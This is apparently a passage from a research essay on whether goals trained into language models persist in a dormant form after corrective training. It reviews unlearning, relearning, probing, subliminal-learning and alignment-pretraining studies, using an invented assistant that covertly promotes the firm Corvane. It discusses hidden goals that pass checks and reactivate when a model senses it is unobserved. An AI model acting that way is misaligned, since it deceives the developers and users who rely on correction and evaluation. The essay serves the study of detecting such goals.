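The researchers' best evidence that something survives comes from the model's internal activity. They trained a model that had memorised nine strings to imitate a second model that had never memorised them. The first model's probability of reciting a string fell from 98 per cent to about 0.0025 per cent. The researchers then fitted a probe to its internal activity on some of the strings and tested whether the probe could recognise a string they had held back. It was right 92 per cent of the time at best,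 compared with 66 per cent for the model that had never memorised the strings.

The second figure is needed to interpret the first. If the researchers had assumed that a model with no memory of the strings would score 50 per cent, they would have overestimated how much the imitator had kept. The 26-point gap is the evidence of retention.

### Comparison with a network that never had it

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, make this comparison for relearning itself. They took image classifiers trained to sort pictures into ten classes and used "unlearning" methods to make them forget one class, such as aeroplanes. These methods change a trained network so that it acts as if it had never seen certain data. For comparison, they trained ten more networks without that class.

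They then showed each network five pictures from the missing class, over and over, until it recognised at least 90 per cent of new pictures from that class.

| Network | Runs that got there | Passes through the five pictures | Accuracy on the other classes by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| Unlearned with SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| Unlearned with POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
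| Unlearned with SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Unlearned with Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

The SSD and POUR-D networks had almost completely stopped recognising the class, yet they relearned it faster than any network that had never seen it. Compared with first learning in the retrained networks, the savings are about two thirds for POUR-D and between a fifth and a half for SSD. The SSD and POUR-D networks also stayed much better at the other nine classes. So they must have kept something that the retrained networks lacked. The exact savings are uncertain because there were only three runs per method.

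The SCRUB networks recovered fastest in the table, in only four or five passes, but their recovery is the least informative because by then they got every picture from the other classes wrong. A network that labels every picture an aeroplane would score the same. As in Samanta and colleagues' false repair, the output came back without the ability to use it correctly. Similarly, in the invented case, a model that answered every question with "Corvane" would not have regained the goal of selling Corvane's products.

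The choice of comparison also matters in language models. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps. When they reintroduced French after 100 steps, the model recovered it almost immediately. When they waited 1,000 steps or more, the model needed nearly as much training to recover French as a model that had only ever learned English needed to learn it.

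The English-only model learned French faster than a network that started from random weights, presumably because the two languages share a lot of structure. If the researchers had compared the bilingual model only with the random network, they would have attributed its whole advantage to retained French, when much of it came from training in English. This is the same error as mistaking practice for memory in Ebbinghaus's experiments. With goals, the equivalent error would be to compare a fine-tuned assistant with a network that has learned nothing about shops, firms or persuasion.

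### Why slow relearning isn't proof of removal

Luo and colleagues examined the process more closely in an artificial language. Each string has 16 symbols and is built by rules at four levels, much as sentences are built from phrases and phrases from words. In the main experiment, every symbol could expand in six ways. They trained a network on the whole language, then fine-tuned it on strings that used only three of the six.

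The network soon stopped using the deleted rules in its output. It could still interpret them in its input, and it predicted the rest of a string about as well when the earlier part used deleted rules as when it did not. This ability took orders of magnitude more training steps to decay. Similarly, a person who has stopped using a word may still understand it when other people use it.

The two kinds of forgetting also have different causes. If every update pushes a weight in the same direction, the distance it moves grows in proportion to the number of steps, *t*. If the pushes vary at random, they partly cancel and the distance grows only with the square root of *t*. With the size of each update written as *η* (the learning rate), the number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore:

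steady push: *t* ∝ 1/*η*

random drift: *t* ∝ 1/*η*²

At a tenth of the learning rate, a steady push would take ten times as many steps to change the network, and random drift would take a hundred times as many. Across three learning rates, Luo and colleagues found that the disappearance of the deleted rules from the network's output fit a steady push, while the decay of its understanding of them fit random drift. So the training data pushed the network to stop using the rules but not to forget them, and the forgetting was a side effect of noise.

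Relearning took longer after longer fine-tuning, and this increase began while the network's understanding was still intact. Part of the delay therefore came from how strongly fine-tuning had suppressed the rules in the network's output. For the lowest level of rules, which a network with random weights learned in very few steps, the fine-tuned network was slower at every stage because training first had to undo the suppression. Its savings would be negative even when its understanding of those rules was fully intact.

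At the three higher levels, relearning was much faster than first learning as long as the understanding lasted. From the latest starting point, only the top-level rules still came back faster than a random network could learn them. These relearning results come from a single training run, so the exact times may not be typical.

Similarly, none of Yong and colleagues' three Amnesiac networks recovered in the time allowed. Yet a simple probe of an Amnesiac network's internal activity could identify the forgotten class 75 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for a network trained without that class. The information was still in the network, but five pictures were not enough to make the network use it again.

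### Return without a reminder

All these relearning tests share the electro-fink problem, because the training used to detect something may also create it. Using a comparison network reduces the problem by showing how much the training can produce on its own. Palit and colleagues avoid it almost entirely, because in their experiments the lost knowledge came back without any training on that knowledge.

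Researchers trained a network on facts about invented people, such as their home towns. The answers for people in group A came from one list, and those for group B came from another. They then fine-tuned the network on new people whose answers all came from group B's list. Nobody from group A appeared in the fine-tuning data. The network's recall of the facts about group A collapsed, partly recovered as the same training continued, and later declined slowly.

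The explanation lies in the scores the network gives to possible answers. For each old fact *a*, the researchers split the change in these scores since the start of fine-tuning into a part that all facts of that type share and a part specific to that fact:

*z*ₐ(*t*) − *z*ₐ(0) = *c*(*t*) + *v*ₐ(*t*)

Suppose that Boston is the right answer for someone in group A and scores 9, while the other towns on A's list score at most 6. Denver, which is on B's list, scores 5. If learning about the new people raises the score of every town on B's list by 5, Denver scores 10 and the network gives the wrong answer, even though Boston still scores higher than every other town on A's list. When the researchers subtracted the shared part *c*(*t*) from the real network's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow erosion remained.

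Once the network had learned each new person's facts, a general push towards B's list no longer helped, so training reversed the shift. When the new people's answers came from both lists, there was no such push, and recall of the old facts declined slowly without collapsing or recovering.

The effect also appeared in OLMo 2 1B, a language model pre-trained on ordinary text. When the researchers taught it random facts about invented people, its recall of facts it already knew fell and then recovered. When they taught it which companies make various real products, its recall of the old facts did not recover however long training continued. Most of those facts returned when the researchers removed the largest direction from the change fine-tuning had made to each table of weights, so the model still held facts that it had stopped giving in its answers. Removing a random direction of the same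 size had no effect.

This is stronger evidence of retention than fast relearning. A network that had never learned where an invented person lives could be right only by chance, and neither training on other people nor removing one direction from the changes to its weights would supply the answer. The facts must therefore have survived in the network. Their recovery is similar to a model's return to promoting Corvane after training on train timetables.

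### What would follow for a goal

All these studies concern facts, rules and skills. None of them gave a model an aim or a character trait, trained it away and measured how quickly it returned. Nadaf's finding that weight edits left a harmful disposition in place comes closer, but it shows that the removal failed rather than that there were savings.

The method could be extended to goals. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to promote Corvane, then trains it to give neutral advice until its answers to 3,000 shopping questions show no bias. A second copy gets only the neutral training. If the first copy promotes Corvane again after five training dialogues and the second needs fifty to start, the savings are 90 per cent.

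As before, a further control would be a third copy that learns to promote a rival firm and then gets the same neutral training. Only an advantage over this copy would be specific to Corvane.

If goals behave like the rules in Luo and colleagues' artificial language, such an advantage would be likely after brief corrective training. The assistant would stop promoting Corvane well before it lost what had supported the promotion, so passing the 3,000 questions would be poor evidence that the goal had been removed. The bilingual model is a reason for caution, however, because 1,000 steps of English, only 1 per cent of the length of its pre-training, removed most of its advantage in relearning French.

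Even savings specific to Corvane would not show that the goal itself had survived. Having a fact is mostly a matter of being able to recall it, but a goal must also steer behaviour. Luo and colleagues gave their fine-tuned network the first half of a string, written partly with deleted rules, and let it write the second half. The network could still interpret the deleted rules, but it continued the string almost entirely with the rules it had kept. An assistant could likewise retain a detailed representation of how to promote Corvane without any tendency to do so. It would relearn quickly even though its goal had been represented rather than dormant.

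The argument from savings doesn't apply to a goal that nobody trained the model to have. In the original invented case, the fifty dialogues were the assistant's first training in promoting Corvane, so there was no earlier learning to make it faster. As far as anyone knows, the same is true of emergent misalignment. A fast start in these cases means the model is learning something new quickly. Password-locked models are different, because the researchers knew those models had the hidden abilities.

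The comparison model would also be hard to build. When researchers train a goal into one copy of a model, they know the other copy lacks it because they left that training out. But if pre-training had produced a malicious goal, every copy would have it. Developers could, at great expense, pre-train another model without any text about malicious characters, but that model would also know less about malice. If it took longer to become misaligned, the reason could be either the missing knowledge or a missing goal.

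## Which tests could tell a dormant goal from an absent one, and what depends on the answer?

Relearning comparisons can't determine whether a goal that pre-training may have produced by accident is dormant or absent, but four other tests could help. Researchers have run tests similar to each of these on parts of speech, facts, preferences or multiple-choice answers, but not on a clear case of a goal.

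### Matched control goals

One test would extend the comparison with a rival firm by training copies of the same model towards several comparable goals and measuring how quickly each copy learns.

The idea comes from research on probes like those in the Othello experiment. A probe may succeed because the network represents something, or only because the probe has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify each word's part of speech. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary had a random label that a probe could only memorise. The difference between the scores is the probe's selectivity:

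selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A simple linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task, a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A more flexible probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. Although the probes did about equally well on the real task, the flexible probe's success is much weaker evidence about the network, because that probe can memorise almost anything.

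Two papers question controls that give each word a random label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects that a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb, always gets the same label in this one, so the control may be an easier kind of task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels isolate what the probe learns by itself. A better approach is to build the control around the particular shortcut one suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes might have been detecting only how far along a chain of reasoning each internal state came from. The paper therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, so that position could not explain the probes' remaining advantage.

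Familiarity with Corvane could be mistaken for a dormant goal, so the control firms should appear in the pre-training text about as often as Corvane does, have names of similar length, sell similar products and be recommended at the same rate at the start.

Suppose researchers find twenty such firms. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) They put each firm's name and products into the same set of dialogues. They then count how many dialogues a fresh copy of the model needs before it promotes the firm in half of a set of checklists, stories and coding tasks. The control firms need 50 dialogues on average, with a standard deviation of 6. Corvane's advantage is:

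advantage = (average for control firms − number for Corvane) / standard deviation

| Invented result | Dialogues needed for Corvane | Advantage | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | 6.0 | Dormant goal |
| Second | 47 | 0.5 | Mere readiness |

In the second case, the model probably learned some of the control goals sooner than Corvane's, so how fast it learned Corvane's is no reason to think it already had that goal. A poor control would have hidden this. If the control were a firm that never appeared in the pre-training text, and the model needed 120 dialogues to learn that firm's goal, 47 would look fast.

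The first result would mean that the model has some specific readiness to promote Corvane, but that is not yet a goal. The readiness could come from training on many articles in which AI assistants recommend Corvane, for example. The second result isn't conclusive either, because a strongly suppressed dormant goal could be slow to return.

Twenty control firms are warranted because some arbitrary preferences are easier to train than others. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) studied subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits. They told a "teacher" model to favour an animal, had it continue lists of numbers or solve maths problems, and deleted any output that mentioned the animal. They then trained a "student" copy of the same model on the rest.

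With the same recipe for every animal, some preferences transferred, some did not, and a few moved in the opposite direction, often when the student had favoured that animal to begin with. Preferences also rose sharply and fell back during training. Researchers who used only one control firm, or measured only at the end, could easily mistake this ordinary variation for a dormant goal.

### Held-out signs

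Researchers could also list the signs of a goal, train the model on some of them and test for the others. In the invented case, the storage boxes, the torch and the tie-break were all signs left out of training, because the dialogues covered only kitchen appliances.

However, a model can also infer such signs from the training data. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. It is much more plausible that the model inferred a nineteenth-century speaker from the old names than that it had a dormant belief about the number of states.

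A useful sign is therefore one that the model would be unlikely to infer. How strongly it favours dormancy depends on a ratio:

weight of a sign = P(sign | dormant goal) / P(sign | goal learned from the dialogues)

Almost any model that promotes Corvane would add Corvane storage boxes to a checklist for moving house. If the probability of this is 0.9 whether the goal was dormant or newly learned, the weight is 1 and the boxes are no evidence either way. But suppose researchers suspect that the goal came from an old advertising campaign for Corvane's green enamel pans. They might expect the model to favour those pans half the time if the goal was dormant, and 1 per cent of the time if it was newly learned. These invented figures give a weight of 50. The researchers must choose which product to look for before they test the model, because anyone who searches long enough will find that it favours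 some product.

Even an unusual sign of a goal can come from text in the model's training data. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Berglund and others, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

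After that training, the tendency was dormant in the sense that it was in the weights and a prompt that didn't mention German brought it out. Speaking German isn't a goal, but the experiment suggests how pre-training could produce a dormant goal. Documents that describe AI assistants as loyal to Corvane might have a similar effect.

### Prediction before training

If some goals are already in a model, a measurement taken before fine-tuning might predict which goals it will adopt fastest. The nearest example concerns facts rather than goals. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the reference codes for 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia (poor coordination). Before training, the model's most probable answer was right for only 2.8 per cent of the terms.

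They also sampled 50 varied answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of the term's code if at least one answer was right. The model learned these codes after 2.9 passes through the training data on average, and the others after 11.4. Among the codes with latent knowledge, those that were right in at least a tenth of the samples took 1.0 pass, and the rest took 3.4.

But by the twentieth pass the model had also learned 69.7 per cent of the codes for which it had shown no latent knowledge. Learning a code therefore did not by itself show that the model's knowledge of it had been latent rather than absent.

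Another part of the experiment more closely resembles awakening dormant knowledge. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on codes for 400 genetics terms and tested it on 379 others that it had at first got wrong. After training, it gave the right code for 5.8 per cent of these, and did so more often where it had latent knowledge. The training examples could hardly have taught it those codes, so the model probably held much of the information already.

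Preferences are harder to predict. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the effects of subliminal training without training the model. They ran the training data through the original model, averaged its internal activity, and added that average to its activity while it answered questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" The table gives their results for Qwen3-14B.

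| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are close, but the Reagan forecast is far too low and the New York forecast is in the wrong direction. The close forecasts are also less impressive than they look, because the researchers tried adding the activity at several strengths and reported the best result.

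This method would not isolate a dormant goal even if it were accurate, because it uses the training data. Adding the average activity from fifty Corvane dialogues may give the model the goal, as a prompt can. A fair test would take a measurement for Corvane and each control firm before the model processes any of the dialogues, then check whether the measurements predict the order in which the model learns to promote the firms. The measurements would also have to predict that order better than the model's familiarity with each firm does.

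### Varied pre-training with fixed fine-tuning

The most direct test is to pre-train several models on text that differs only in the suspected source of the goal, give them all the same fine-tuning, and compare the results.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this for text about AI in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on ordinary text without the documents that discussed AI, which were about 9 per cent of the total. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

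They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad course of action for an AI system. One question was whether to make a successor loyal to its developers' goals or to the model's own. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts, and the synthetic documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. Finally, they gave all four models the same post-training, first on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse replies.

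| Pre-training text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions | Bad choices after post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The last column shows results for models told to be helpful, honest and harmless. Without that instruction, the model with added good behaviour made bad choices 13 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the ordinary model.

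Descriptions of AI in pre-training text can change what a model does, and the difference can remain after identical post-training. The model improved on the textbook questions, so it had not just memorised answers to the situations in its documents. Bad examples made the base model slightly worse on the article questions, but after post-training that model did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

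But these tendencies were not dormant, because the base models already differed when a prompt told them that they were AI systems. Pre-training had therefore affected how they portrayed such a system. With a dormant goal, the models would behave alike at first and diverge only under some further condition or after the same fine-tuning.

In one of two follow-up experiments on further training, Tice and colleagues trained the finished models on about 728 million more tokens of harmless questions and programming tasks. The rates of bad choices stayed about where post-training had left them. If post-training had only masked the tendencies from pre-training, the extra training might have brought them back.

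In the other, they fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Every model became broadly misaligned, and none of the four kinds of pre-training was consistently better at preventing it. This is evidence against the idea that stories about evil machines give a model a dormant goal that harmful fine-tuning later activates, because if they did, the model pre-trained without those stories should have resisted misalignment. It doesn't rule out every dormant goal, since that model's training data still included human villains. The comparison also used final rates of misalignment, so it could have missed a difference in how quickly the models became misaligned.

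Each model cost about $35,000 to pre-train, so there was only one per condition, and some of the differences could be due to chance. Removing text from the training data also removes knowledge. The model trained without discussion of AI gave answers closer to random on personality questions, probably because it had learned little about how an AI system should behave.

A Corvane version would therefore need two models, one trained on documents describing AI assistants as loyal to Corvane and the other on the same number of neutral documents about the firm. If both passed the 3,000 shopping questions but the first started promoting Corvane after far fewer dialogues, familiarity with the firm could not explain the difference.

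### Why evidence from the fine-tuned model is not enough

All four tests need the model as it was before fine-tuning, although examining only the fine-tuned model would be easier. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal activity of models before and after narrow fine-tuning as they processed the first few words of unrelated web pages. The difference was often enough to reveal the subject of the training. An AI investigator given these differences identified the broad subject for 91 per cent of 33 fine-tuned models, compared with 39 per cent for an investigator that could only chat with the models.

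Twenty of those models had learned false facts that the researchers invented, such as bad instructions for baking cakes. The models can't have held those facts before training, yet the traces were clear. Subtracting the earlier activity from the later activity also cancels whatever stayed the same, so the result shows only what changed. A trace of Corvane would therefore appear whether the dialogues had created a goal or activated one.

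Finding no trace is also weak evidence that a goal is absent. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the training data, the traces faded, but some models still learned the false facts quite well.

A model's own account of its goals has a similar problem. In *Language Models Can Articulate Their Implicit Goals*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on examples of risky choices that never described the policy behind them. Afterwards the model could state that it took risks. A fine-tuned Corvane model might also report that it favours Corvane, and the report could be accurate.

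The training that creates a policy can also create the ability to report it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a model trained with a rank-one adapter in a single layer accurately reported its own risk-taking. Adding one fixed direction to the original model's activations had the same effect. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour changed their predictions when researchers changed that behaviour. An accurate report of this kind describes the present model and provides no separate record of the earlier one.

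Many self-reports aren't specific to the model that gives them. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, then compared the predictions with what the models did. The average correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, so the models seemed to be describing AI assistants as a group.

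Models' reports about their past can improve if researchers supply the missing measurements. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, trained adapters that let a fine-tuned model describe how its safety had changed. They obtained the correct answers by testing 213 fine-tuned models and the originals on the same harmful requests. The adapters also worked on new models, but they had learned to report changes in measured behaviour. A goal that was dormant in the original model would not have shown up in those measurements, so if fine-tuning activated it, the adapters would describe it as a new tendency.

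### Does the distinction matter in practice?

Someone could accept all this and still object that the distinction doesn't matter, because if fifty dialogues are enough to make a model promote Corvane, the developer has a problem whether the goal was dormant or absent. The strength of this objection depends on who can train the model after its release.

The distinction matters most for a frozen model, one that a developer deploys without changing its weights again, because the short training run in the objection never happens. Such a model can pursue an absent goal only when a prompt supplies it, as the opening words did in the paperclip confession. A dormant goal needs only the right circumstances to become active, such as a sign that nobody will review the model's replies. Ordinary users could provide that sign by accident many times a day.

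The objection is stronger for a model that keeps learning from its users, since training is then part of normal use. Different data are dangerous in the two cases. Unrelated data, such as train timetables, might be enough to activate a dormant goal, whereas a model without the goal would have to learn it from data that somehow convey it.

In subliminal learning, however, such data can look innocent. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried a keyword search and a language model as a judge, and neither detected the bias in any of their datasets. A developer may therefore do better to restrict the training itself. Yanagisawa and colleagues penalised the student for departing from the original model's predictions, most heavily at the start of training. In the experiments with maths problems, this cut the average rise in preference for the teacher's animal from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points, while the student's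 gain in maths fell only from 23.0 to 22.2 points. Penalties applied late in training worked less well.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train it and nobody can enforce such a penalty. The distinction hardly matters if someone wants a model that sells kettles, because fifty dialogues will produce one either way. But most people who download a model want something else, and may run it unchanged or train it for an unrelated purpose. A dormant goal could affect them without anyone intending it. The developer also can't recall the copies. A dormant goal is in all of them from the start, whereas an absent goal spreads only if someone trains it into each copy or shares a copy that already has it.

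The distinction also affects where a developer should spend money. If pre-training produced the goal, changing the pre-training data might prevent it. Tice and colleagues found that adding examples of good behaviour worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Adding the examples only in the last 1 per cent of base training kept most of the benefit. Average performance on tests of ability fell by two to four percentage points.

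The form of the examples seems to matter. Marks and colleagues recommend stories in which AI systems behave admirably, but Tice and colleagues got much better results from short documents about specific high-stakes decisions than from long fiction. But the short documents resembled the test questions more closely, which may explain part of the difference.

If the goal is absent but easily acquired, changing the pre-training data is a poor remedy. A model that could not learn to sell kettles from fifty dialogues would probably have to know very little about selling, and customers want models with that knowledge. It makes more sense to safeguard fine-tuning by controlling who can do it, penalising early drift or using inoculation prompts. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, better pre-training text greatly improved the models' default behaviour but did not reliably protect them from brief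 fine-tuning on harmful advice.
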